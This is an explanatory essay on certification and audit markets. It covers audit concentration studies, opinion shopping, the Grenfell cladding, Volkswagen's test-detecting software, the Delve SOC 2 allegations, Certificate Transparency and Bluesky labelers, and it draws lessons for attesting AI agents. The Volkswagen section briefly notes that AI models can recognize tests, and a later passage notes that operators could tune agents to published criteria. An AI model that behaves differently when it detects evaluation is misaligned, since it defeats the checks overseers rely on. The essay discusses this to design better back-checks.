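Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have their accounts audited, and mergers have left four large firms, the Big Four, with most of the work. Researchers have asked whether audits are better in cities where a few firms dominate or where more firms compete. They usually measure dominance with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. The index is 0.25 for four firms of equal size and 1 for a monopoly.

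*Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality* (Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang, 2010) examines 27,756 annual accounts from 2000 to 2006. It judges audits by companies' accruals, the adjustments that separate reported profit from cash flow, such as counting a sale before the customer pays. Accruals are legitimate but involve judgment, so managers can use them to manipulate profits. A statistical model predicts a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and equipment, and researchers treat a large gap between actual and predicted accruals as a sign of a weak audit.

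Kallapur and colleagues found smaller unexplained accruals in cities with more concentrated audit markets, but the effect was modest. Among the 40 metropolitan areas where all the largest audit firms operated, the concentration index averaged 0.245 in the more populous areas and 0.315 in the less populous ones. They estimated that an increase of that size would reduce unexplained accruals by about 0.26% of a company's assets, compared with an average of 11.8%.

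One explanation is that concentration makes honesty more profitable. *Audit Market Structure and Audit Pricing* (2017) examined 90 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2013 and found that auditors in concentrated markets charged higher fees and gave new clients fewer discounts. The reputation inequality implies that an auditor with a larger margin has more to lose.

But permanent differences between cities, such as wages or the kinds of companies based there, can distort comparisons between them. The fee study's results differed from earlier ones because it controlled for these differences. Kallapur and colleagues adjust their main estimates for industry and year but not for these permanent differences. Their result held when they used a statistical technique to check whether good auditors had created the concentration by attracting clients, but they still considered it premature to base policy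 on it.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, measured audit failure more directly, by whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They also found worse results where auditors faced more competition. Corrections are stronger evidence of error than unusual accruals, but only discovered errors get corrected. If rivals or new auditors are more likely to uncover old mistakes, audits in competitive cities will look worse than they are.

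Boone, Khurana and Raman's *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* reached the opposite conclusion with data from 2003 to 2009. It examined companies that met analysts' profit forecasts but would have missed them without unusually favorable accruals. Auditors were more tolerant of these accruals in cities where a few firms held most of the audit market. Such a client badly wants a particular answer, like an operator that needs a pass to get its agent through a gatekeeper. The study's weakness is that a company can have favorable accruals for honest reasons.

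Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) studied the accounts of companies in 42 countries and measured the Big Four's combined market share separately from how evenly they divided it. The Big Four's clients tended to have better accounts where the combined share was larger, but worse accounts where the four firms divided it less evenly. The Herfindahl index rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Countries also differ in their laws and accounting practices, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of market structure.

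| Study | Sign of a weak audit | Where audits looked worse |
|---|---|---|
| Kallapur and colleagues | Large unexplained accruals, up or down | Competitive US cities |
| Newton, Wang and Wilkins | Accounts that needed correcting later | Competitive US cities |
| Boone and colleagues | Accruals that turned a missed forecast into a hit | Concentrated US cities |
| Francis and colleagues | Several properties of reported profits | Countries where the Big Four's shares were uneven |

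The findings can all be true, since an auditor with little competition might be careful with most clients but lenient with an important one that is about to miss a forecast. The studies also cover different years, and US audit regulation changed greatly after 2002. None of the studies involved repeating an audit, the way engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution measurements, so their conclusions about auditors' conduct are inferences from accounts that managers prepared.

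Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* describes research by Ciconte, who found that a lack of competition to audit the largest companies wasn't a problem. Many of these companies need technology and expertise that only the Big Four have. Testing complex agents could require similarly expensive skills, in which case a few capable attestors might do better than many weak ones.

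### Opinion shopping

A company that expects a bad audit opinion can look for a more lenient auditor. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, showed that it is misleading to test whether this works by checking if companies get better opinions after changing auditors. Early studies had found no such improvement and suggested that opinion-shopping didn't work.

Companies that switch auditors can receive bad opinions more often than those that stay, even when switching helps them. Suppose 100 troubled companies each have a 60% chance of a bad opinion from their current auditor and a 50% chance from a new one. If they all switch, about 50 will get bad opinions. That is ten fewer than if they had stayed, but probably still a much higher share than among healthy companies that stayed. Lennox used data on British companies to predict what opinion each would have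 received if it had made the opposite decision about switching. The companies would have received bad opinions more often, which suggests that they were shopping successfully for better ones.

The result depends on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor issued. A company may also change auditors for a reason that independently improves its prospects, such as new management, and the model could misclassify this as opinion shopping.

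*Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) studied auditors' opinions on US companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. It found that companies successfully shopped for favorable opinions, mainly where auditors faced more competition. Shopping was more likely when a company dismissed its auditor late in the reporting period, by which time it may have had a good idea of what the auditor would say.

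A company can also shop for a lenient auditor by keeping one it already has, according to a summary from the American Accounting Association. Counting how often operators change attestors would therefore miss some of the shopping.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms when its client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. The next month, Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, many clients left, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, after its business was already gone.

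If investors had valued Andersen's audits, doubts about the firm should have reduced the value of its clients other than Enron. Chaney and Philipich (2002), cited by Kallapur and colleagues, found that news of the shredding affected the share prices of clients of Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron, more than those of Andersen's other clients. A loss of reputation could explain the difference, but Houston is also a center of the energy industry, and Enron's failure could have hurt energy companies regardless of who audited them.

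Andersen's collapse shows that an auditor can lose its whole business, as the reputation inequality assumes. But that risk hadn't kept Andersen honest. Andersen had also remained one of the Big Five after an earlier scandal, in which it paid $7 million in 2001 to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of Waste Management. It is also unclear how much of the collapse was due to lost trust and how much to the criminal indictment, which threatened Andersen's legal ability to audit public companies.

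Andersen's size may have weakened the threat of losing its reputation. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000 for auditing and other work, which made it a vital client for the Houston office. Staff in that office stood to gain from keeping Enron happy, while partners and employees across the firm shared the damage if it lost its reputation. A large attestor could have the same problem if it paid staff according to how many clients they kept.

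### Inspecting the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals. It inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the working papers support the firm's conclusions. They don't normally repeat the audit, so this is a weaker check than Gujarat's second set of measurements.

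Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even auditors whose clients are listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups did not differ in these ways before inspections began.

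Countries that admit inspectors may have tightened their own rules at the same time, which could explain some of the improvement. But the timing of the improvement makes it unlikely that permanent differences between countries explain it.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed audit firms over time. After inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave more clients adverse opinions on those controls. The increase was probably not just false alarms from defensive auditors, because they also issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements and who deserved them. Fees rose too, which suggests that the auditors were doing extra work.

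Inspection can also change which auditors clients choose. Mert and Angela Pettinicchio used inspection findings to measure audit quality and found that clients preferred auditors with better results. Clients want different things, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the evidence on opinion shopping. A company with sound accounts may gain from hiring an auditor that investors trust, while a company with something to hide wants a lenient one. Public inspection results help the first company find a suitable auditor, but they might also help the second find a lenient one.

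An inspector that is independent of the firms it inspects can still depend on politicians for its survival, as the PCAOB does. The board's position has become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The final law omitted the provision, but the board's chair left that July, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and replaced most of the other members.

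### When competition helps

Competition seems to improve the work of stock analysts. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) that found positive effects, and suggest two reasons why analysts differ from rating agencies. The investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, whereas companies pay for their own credit ratings. Analysts also make short-term predictions that soon prove right or wrong, while many bonds don't mature until 10 or 20 years after their first rating.

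Who pays the attestor probably matters most. New York's drivers wanted their cars to pass inspection, so garages competed to pass them. Attestors that sell to websites have better incentives, but that arrangement may not last. Rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when they switched to charging issuers. Becker and Milbourn cite White's observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Published attestations are even easier to share than photocopied ratings, so attestors that start by charging websites may end up charging operators instead.

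Competition also works better when people discover errors, as they can with attestations about crawlers. Nobody retests a car after it leaves the garage, though, so a false pass usually goes undetected.

Inspection can make up for this, but only if inspectors can detect the kind of cheating clients want. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109, yet the leniency Bennett and colleagues measured persisted under that system. In sovereign ratings, by contrast, greater regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Adding attestors will probably produce more false passes if operators choose their attestors, errors stay hidden and nobody inspects the attestors' work.

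## Case histories of product and security certification

Statistical studies can show that certifiers are lenient on average, but they rarely show how a particular false pass happened. Case histories can, because they record who paid the certifier, what it checked, how the failure became known and who acted on it.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because the tower was clad in aluminum panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The manufacturer, a French subsidiary of Arconic, had paid the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, to assess the panels.

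Builders could rivet the panels flat or hang them as folded boxes called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. In 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms, and the cassettes did far worse. Arconic didn't give the BBA the cassette result. The BBA's certificate, issued in January 2008, relied on tests of riveted panels but covered both forms.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. It also blamed the BBA for incompetence and "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". The BBA's contracts entitled it to information about product changes, but it didn't hold manufacturers to those contracts.

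Most of the insulation behind the panels came from another company, Celotex. A test wall containing the insulation failed in early 2014. Celotex then added fire-resistant boards at critical points, and a second wall passed in May. The published test report left out the boards. This resembles attestation shopping, except that Celotex went back to the same laboratory with a different wall.

Nobody outside these companies could see the missing results until the inquiry used its legal powers to obtain internal emails and test reports. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the country's certifiers, oversaw the BBA. The inquiry found that UKAS had relied too much on the candor of the organizations it assessed, so it could be deceived in the same way as the BBA.

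UKAS suspended all of the BBA's accreditation on February 26, 2026, according to its *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension*. The suspension, which was still in force in mid-June according to NFRC's *UKAS and BBA Release Statements Updating Industry on Suspension* (2026), came more than eight years after the fire and isn't necessarily connected to it.

The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over certification, attach the supporting test results to each certificate and require manufacturers to hand over a product's full testing history. The full history matters more than the supporting results, because Arconic and Celotex both had a good result to show. An attestation for an AI agent could list every earlier assessment of the same version, although operators could still hide tests they ran privately.

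### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

US carmakers test their own vehicles and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issues the approval and repeats some of the tests. In Europe, carmakers paid a testing service and could choose which country's authority would approve the car for the whole European Union. Both systems relied on laboratory tests in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds.

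Volkswagen wrote software that recognized emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal driving. The engineers weren't looking for fraud. In 2013 they put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet it on the road. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers in a California state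 laboratory.

The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after the regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. Outsiders found the discrepancy, but getting an explanation took a regulator that could keep cars off the market.

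Repeating the official test would have exposed nothing, even if the second tester had been fully independent. Gujarat's back-checks worked partly because the engineers arrived unannounced and measured ordinary operation. AI models can sometimes recognize tests too, so a back-check on an agent should resemble normal use as closely as possible and run from accounts and addresses that the operator can't link to an attestor.

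### The allegations against Delve

Software companies that want large customers often need a SOC 2 report, for which a licensed accounting firm tests their security controls, such as limits on who can see customer data. The company being audited pays the accounting firm. The startup Delve sells software that prepares companies for these audits and can also introduce those companies to auditors.

In March 2026 a former client of Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), accused the company of faking compliance, citing other clients' experience and a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a security test when the client seriously considered a competitor. DeepDelver also alleges that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months used the same two audit firms.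 If so, those firms had more to lose by upsetting Delve than by upsetting any single client.

#### What the leaked reports contain

The most quoted figure, as Chio (2026) puts it in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver's own, narrower finding was that 493 of the 494 files contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Many files were drafts, and a few were apparently trial runs, with "sdf" typed in place of a company's name. Reports written from the same template will share sentences even if an auditor examines each company properly.

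In 259 of the files, the auditor was supposed to have tested the controls over a period of months. DeepDelver found that the auditors' test procedures and conclusions were the same in all 259, including a sentence with a missing word. According to every file, the company had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is about two in a million.

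Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its systems. DeepDelver compared drafts with the reports that companies later published and says the text hadn't changed. According to the allegations, audit firms signed conclusions that Delve had written in advance, without correcting them.

#### The denials

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company doesn't issue reports, that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final opinions, and that clients can choose their own auditor. It also says that the auditors provide the templates and that overlapping language is normal in the industry. That could explain why the descriptions of security controls matched, but it doesn't adequately explain why 259 companies had identical test results.

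In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologized to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company "fell short" as it grew. Kaushik said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched audits. But Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack and a "coordinated smear campaign", and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. Accorp, one of the two audit firms, publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a business blog.

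#### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, as The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports. Two people have named Delve as a co-defendant in a federal lawsuit over a data breach at another company, Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Chio, who runs a company that assesses vendors' risks, noted in May that the allegations against Delve remained unproven.

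The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for these audits, had anticipated the danger. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published in February, warned that auditors could compromise their independence by accepting referrals from platforms that promised clients favorable outcomes. In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* told auditors to look closely at the terms of their contracts with such platforms.

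The AICPA then changed how accounting firms review one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* doesn't mention Delve, but it describes the same pattern of firms using identical reports, sample sizes and tests for different clients. It warns that reading one file often doesn't reveal the problem. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may now compare about five files from different partners. From June 1, staff also planned to contact reviewers early when a firm due for review did SOC 2 work.

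Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls, though customers may treat enrollment itself as a sign of quality. In October the AICPA began consulting on changes to the criteria for SOC 2 audits (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), but better criteria won't help if an auditor doesn't test against them.

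Customers could have checked some controls themselves. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to pick 5 to 10 of their own advertised controls at random and see if the evidence exists. If a tenth of the controls were fictitious, ten checks would find at least one 65% of the time. But a customer reading a single report could not see that hundreds of others contained the same conclusions. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports privately, so the pattern became visible only through a leak.

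### How public logs expose website certificates

Website certificates, by contrast, are all public. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, the bank's site presents a certificate that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Website owners choose the issuer and often pay it, although Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, issues certificates for free. Visitors rely on the certificate but neither choose nor pay the issuer.

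A false certificate lets an attacker who can intercept the connection pose as a bank's website. Browsers accept certificates from many issuers, and almost any of them can vouch for almost any site. A bank that uses a very careful issuer is therefore still exposed to mistakes by careless ones.

In 2011, intruders broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not tell the public. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the issuers Google used, and asked about it on a public forum. Investigators later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate.

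Most websites had no such list in anybody's browser. Google engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a preliminary version to several logs, which different organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The issuer puts these promises into the finished certificate.
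4. The browser checks for them when it connects and rejects a certificate that has too few. Chrome and Safari have required this since 2018, and Firefox since 2025.
5. Anyone can download the logs and search them. Free services alert website owners when a new certificate appears for their domain.

A domain owner who sees a certificate that nobody at the company ordered can ask the issuer to revoke it. The issuer must do so within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, and must publicly explain what went wrong. Outsiders can spot other faults, such as a missing field or a forbidden expiry date.

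The logs themselves need checking, and hashes (short digests that change if the data changes) allow this with little computation. A log hashes every certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it signs. Suppose a log holds eight certificates, A to H. To prove that C is among them, it supplies the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. Anyone can combine these with C to recompute the final hash and compare it with the signed one. For a billion certificates, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. If a log later altered or deleted an old certificate, its new final hash would be inconsistent with the earlier one, and anyone who had kept the earlier one could prove it.

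A dishonest log operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so those who watch the logs need to compare what they have received. The system shortens the time before somebody notices a false certificate, but it doesn't prevent false certificates.

| False certificate or approval | Issued | Publicly exposed | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cladding used at Grenfell | January 2008 | After June 2017 | A fire and a public inquiry |
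| Volkswagen's US diesels | From about 2008 | September 2015 | Road tests and pressure from regulators |
| DigiNotar's for Google | July 10, 2011 | Late August 2011 | Chrome's built-in list |
| Symantec's for Google | September 14, 2015 | September 18, 2015 | Public logs |

Google watches its own domains closely, so the last row shows how quickly a false certificate can be detected through the logs at best. A small business that never checks the logs might not learn of one for months.

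### How browsers removed three issuers

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days of the Iranian report. Browsers then warned visitors to every site that used its certificates, and the Dutch government, which relied on DigiNotar for its online services, had to find replacements quickly. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011.

Symantec was much harder to remove, because in 2015 it had issued over 30% of all valid certificates. After the false Google certificate was discovered that September, Symantec said its staff had issued 23 test certificates without the owners' permission. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec's count eventually grew to more than 2,600, mostly for domains that nobody had registered. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found another batch in the logs.

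Google began by investigating 127 Symantec certificates but soon questioned at least 30,000, because Symantec had let partner companies check applicants without proper supervision. Symantec called Google's statements exaggerated and said that only the 127 were at fault. Most of the 30,000 would have looked normal in a log, since a log records a certificate's contents, not how carefully anyone checked the applicant. Chrome phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates during 2018, which gave sites time to switch. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

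Browser makers stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust after less dramatic failures. In 2024 Entrust admitted issuing more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required field. The omission gave attackers no obvious opening, but the rules still required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. It delayed because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates that November, Mozilla adopted a similar cutoff for Firefox, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. Entrust had put its paying customers' convenience ahead of the rules, much as the BBA did, but in Entrust's case browser makers were monitoring compliance and could reject its certificates.

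### Why competition among issuers isn't enough

Website owners can choose among many certificate issuers, but competition gives those issuers little reason to be careful. Owners mostly want a certificate that browsers accept. If browsers accept two issuers equally, the stricter one offers its customers more paperwork and hardly any more protection. Attestation shopping is especially dangerous here because an attacker will look for the weakest issuer and needs only one false pass.

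Public logs make discovery more likely, and removal by the major browsers takes away nearly all of an issuer's future business, so both raise the limit in the reputation inequality. Symantec's certificates were about to stop working, so its customers had a reason to leave without studying its record.

Competition makes it practical for a gatekeeper to punish an issuer by removing it, because other issuers offer similar products. If Symantec had been the only issuer, browsers could have removed it only by breaking every secure website. Phasing the removals also helped, because a threat to break a third of the web overnight wouldn't have been credible.

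Browser makers also judge the auditors. Issuers hire auditors to certify that they follow the rules, and both DigiNotar and Symantec had passed such audits. In 2016, Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese issuer, had backdated certificates, so it stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. No customer who relies on SOC 2 reports has comparable power over an audit firm.

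The arrangement depends heavily on the browser makers' honesty. Google makes the most popular browser, runs some of the certificate logs and issues certificates itself, so it could gain by treating a rival issuer harshly. Mozilla discusses most of its cases on public forums, where the accused issuer and outsiders can respond, and other browser makers decide separately. This makes abuse easier to notice, though an issuer that only Chrome removed would still lose most of its customers.

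Public logs would help less with behavioral attestations than they do with certificates. A website owner can spot false certificates in a log because it knows which ones it ordered, and it wants them revoked. The operator of a misbehaving agent may also know that its pass is false, but it has every reason to keep quiet, and nobody else can tell from the log entry alone. A log would still expose an attestor that gave hundreds of agents the same conclusions or passed a thousand in a day. It would expose attestation shopping only if attestors had to record each assessment when it began, so that operators couldn't hide failed ones.

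### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers had a direct interest in accurate tests of electrical equipment, because they paid for fires when unsafe equipment passed and could lose customers who wanted to use electricity when safe equipment failed. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, a young engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year Merrill opened a small laboratory in Chicago with insurers' money, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

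Manufacturers later began paying for the tests, but insurers kept sponsoring UL for decades. UL also sends inspectors to factories unannounced to check that products still match the samples it tested. AI agents raise the same problem, since the version in use may differ from the version that passed.

In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had obtained UL listings by deception. The fraud came out because the buyer had looked into the company's records. An insurer that covered losses caused by AI agents would have a similar reason to pay for accurate attestations, at least for harm that leads to claims. It would care less about an agent that ignored robots.txt, since the websites would bear most of the harm.

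### Kosher certification

Food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify their products as kosher, meaning that they comply with Jewish dietary law. Several hundred agencies operate in the US. Customers usually can't detect a violation by sight or taste, so the theory predicts widespread leniency. *Kosher* (Lytton, 2013) describes such a market in early 20th-century New York, where fraud was rampant in the kosher meat trade and rabbis competed for supervision fees.

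Lytton argues that modern agencies are much more reliable, partly because they rely on their rivals' certificates. A cookie may contain flavorings, oils and emulsifiers from a dozen factories, each certified by a different agency. The agency that certifies the cookie has to decide whose certificates to accept for the ingredients. If it accepts one from a careless rival, its own certificate may be wrong. If it refuses, the rival's clients that make ingredients can no longer sell to many food manufacturers, so they have reason to find a stricter agency.

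Lytton also credits the agencies' religious commitment and a small group of observant consumers who care intensely about mistakes and talk to one another. Money alone might not have produced the same result. The large agencies pay their inspectors themselves, so a factory manager can't directly reward a lenient one.

These pressures are weaker at a local butcher, which sells to households rather than to other certified producers. In 2013 a private investigator filmed the owner of a Los Angeles kosher meat shop bringing in boxes while the supervisor was away. The rabbinical council that certified the shop withdrew its approval just before Passover, after customers had bought their meat for the holiday.

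AI agents that delegate work could make attestors depend on one another, the way food certifiers do because of ingredients. An attestor that vouches for a travel agent, for example, might have to rely on another attestor's claims about the payment agent that the travel agent uses. It would then have reason to repeat some of the other attestor's tests and to reject its claims if they proved unreliable. But unless it lost something when the payment agent misbehaved, it could accept every attestation and blame the other attestor.

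### What case histories leave out

Case histories cover failures that were discovered, usually the spectacular ones. When a certifier persuades a manufacturer to fix a dangerous product before it goes on sale, there is little to write about. Routine discipline also gets little attention. UKAS's *Sanctions* lists 19 organizations that UKAS suspended completely between April and June 2026, including 13 medical laboratories and two certification bodies. It also lists three whose accreditation UKAS withdrew.

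Case histories also leave out failures that nobody has discovered, which can make an open system look worse than a secretive one. Suppose one system issues 1,000 false certificates and outsiders discover 1% of them, while another issues 20 and outsiders discover 90%. The first will have 10 known failures and the second 18, although the first issued 50 times as many false certificates. Entrust's missing field became a public scandal because anyone could read its certificates. A similar omission in a confidential SOC 2 report might never have become known.

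Hindsight also makes causes look clearer than they are. The Grenfell inquiry found a certifier eager to please its customers, but other certifiers may have been just as eager without a fatal fire following. To learn how much that eagerness matters, researchers would also have to examine certifiers that haven't failed. They would have to back-check a random sample of certificates, as the researchers in Gujarat did, to estimate how often certificates are false.

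## Independent labelers on social networks

Back-checks are difficult when certifiers keep their evidence private. On the social network Bluesky, labels are usually public, so researchers have been able to check them. Bluesky also resembles an open market of attestors more closely than product certification does.

### How Bluesky divides the work

*Composable Moderation* (Graber, 2023) describes Bluesky's plan to let anyone publish labels, let users subscribe to the labelers they want, and let each app or user decide what a label does.

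In practice, the app has most of the power. Bluesky's app applies the company's own labeler to every new account, while users have to find and subscribe to any others. *AT Moderation Architecture*, by the Bluesky engineer bnewbold.net, explains that an app can even make a labeler mandatory. The servers that deliver posts to apps can also refuse a labeler's output entirely.

Few users seem to subscribe to labelers other than the default. Skywatch Blue, one of several independent labelers that astral100 listed, had about 7,900 subscribers at the time. Bluesky (2026) counted 41.4 million users at the end of 2025, so roughly one user in 5,000 subscribed to Skywatch.

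Bluesky gives outsiders more influence when it chooses them. It lets 21 "Trusted Verifiers", such as news organizations, confirm who runs an account, and the app shows a badge. By the end of 2025 they had verified 777 accounts, compared with 3,567 that Bluesky had verified directly.

### Who uses labels and blocklists

Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies*, collected every label they could find in April 2025 and counted 307 active labelers. Outside labelers had issued 34.5 million labels, almost three times Bluesky's 12.3 million. Those totals are weak evidence of outside labelers' influence, because most people never see a label from a service they haven't subscribed to.

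Sokoto and colleagues also measured blocklists, which are cruder than labels. Anyone could start a list, and subscribers automatically blocked every account on it, including accounts its owner added later. The researchers found 39,589 lists, of which 56% had no subscribers. The 100 most popular lists had 66% of all subscribers and were created by 79 people.

Those people make mistakes. Almost a third of the accounts on blocklists had never posted anything, yet some of them were on lists meant to stop spam. Subscribers also usually can't check one list against another, because few accounts appear on both. Among 178 lists with at least 1,000 subscribers, 95% of pairs had no more than 34 accounts in common. This isn't evidence that the lists disagree, since a list of spammers and a list of far-right accounts have different purposes.

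Blocklists contain some useful information. Of the accounts that Bluesky removed, 38% were on a list with at least one subscriber, compared with 9% of all users. But very active accounts attract both blocks and complaints. When Sokoto and colleagues trained a model to predict which users others would block, popularity and activity mattered much more than how toxic the posts were. Volunteer attestors might likewise examine famous agents closely and miss obscure ones.

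Blocking also did not make people behave better. In the four weeks after accounts reached a given level of blocking, they tended to post more and gain followers. Subscribers could avoid these accounts, but everyone else still saw them.

### How accurate and how fast Bluesky's labeler is

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own labeler had labeled as harmful or sensitive in 2025, drawn in nearly equal numbers from nine categories. Two researchers reviewed each post, and a third broke ties. They judged that 83.7% of the posts deserved a label of some kind.

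| Label | Who mostly applies it | Median delay after posting | Researchers agreed a label was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | Software | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Threat | Moderators | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | Moderators | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | Moderators | 8.4 days | 51% |

The headline figure understates the accuracy of a typical label, because "porn" is by far the most common one. Weighting each category by its actual size raises agreement to about 95%. The figure for "rude" may also be too low, because nearly all the posts with that label were replies and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation.

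Labels about conduct toward other people took longer to issue and were more disputed than labels about what an image contains. Attestations about agents' behavior would vary in the same way. Software can quickly establish that a crawler fetched a forbidden page, but somebody has to read the conversation to decide whether an agent pressured a customer.

The researchers judged 27 posts harmful in a separate random sample of 1,000, and Bluesky had labeled only six of them. With so few harmful posts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 42%. The software caught six of the ten posts in categories it handles, while moderators had labeled none of the other 17, probably because they mostly look at reported posts.

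A missing label therefore gave almost no evidence that a post was harmless. A random post had a 2.7% chance of being harmful, and an unlabeled post had a 2.1% chance.

Singh and colleagues could also investigate why the software missed some harmful images. Bluesky sends images to Hive, a commercial service that scores them for features such as nudity or blood. In 2024 Bluesky published the rules that turn those scores into labels. When the researchers applied the rules to 336 labeled images, they reproduced a label for 311. They then took the most similar unlabeled image for each one and found 36 harmful images that Bluesky had missed. In 22 of these cases, Hive had detected something relevant, but its score was below Bluesky's cutoff.

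Publishing the rules makes this kind of audit possible, but it also makes them easier to game. Anyone with access to Hive could keep editing an image until it scored just under the cutoff. If an attestor published its exact test for agents, operators could do the same with their agents.

Singh and colleagues left outside labelers for future work, so their results show how well one company's default service performs, but not whether 300 competitors do better.

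### Appeals and reversals

In 2025, 267,509 Bluesky users appealed at least one decision, and Bluesky says a human reviewed every appeal. The company says this is less than 1% of its users and concludes that most decisions go unchallenged. But people may not know about a label, or may not think an appeal is worth the trouble. The share of appeals that succeed would be more informative, but Bluesky's account of the process doesn't include it.

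Singh and colleagues found 206,724 withdrawn labels on posts in the public record. Bluesky typically applied a "spam" label within two seconds of a post appearing, but the median withdrawal came more than six weeks after the post. The median for "rude" and "intolerant" labels was about two weeks. By then, few people would still have been reading the post. An agent that lost access to websites for six weeks because of a mistaken label could lose most of its customers.

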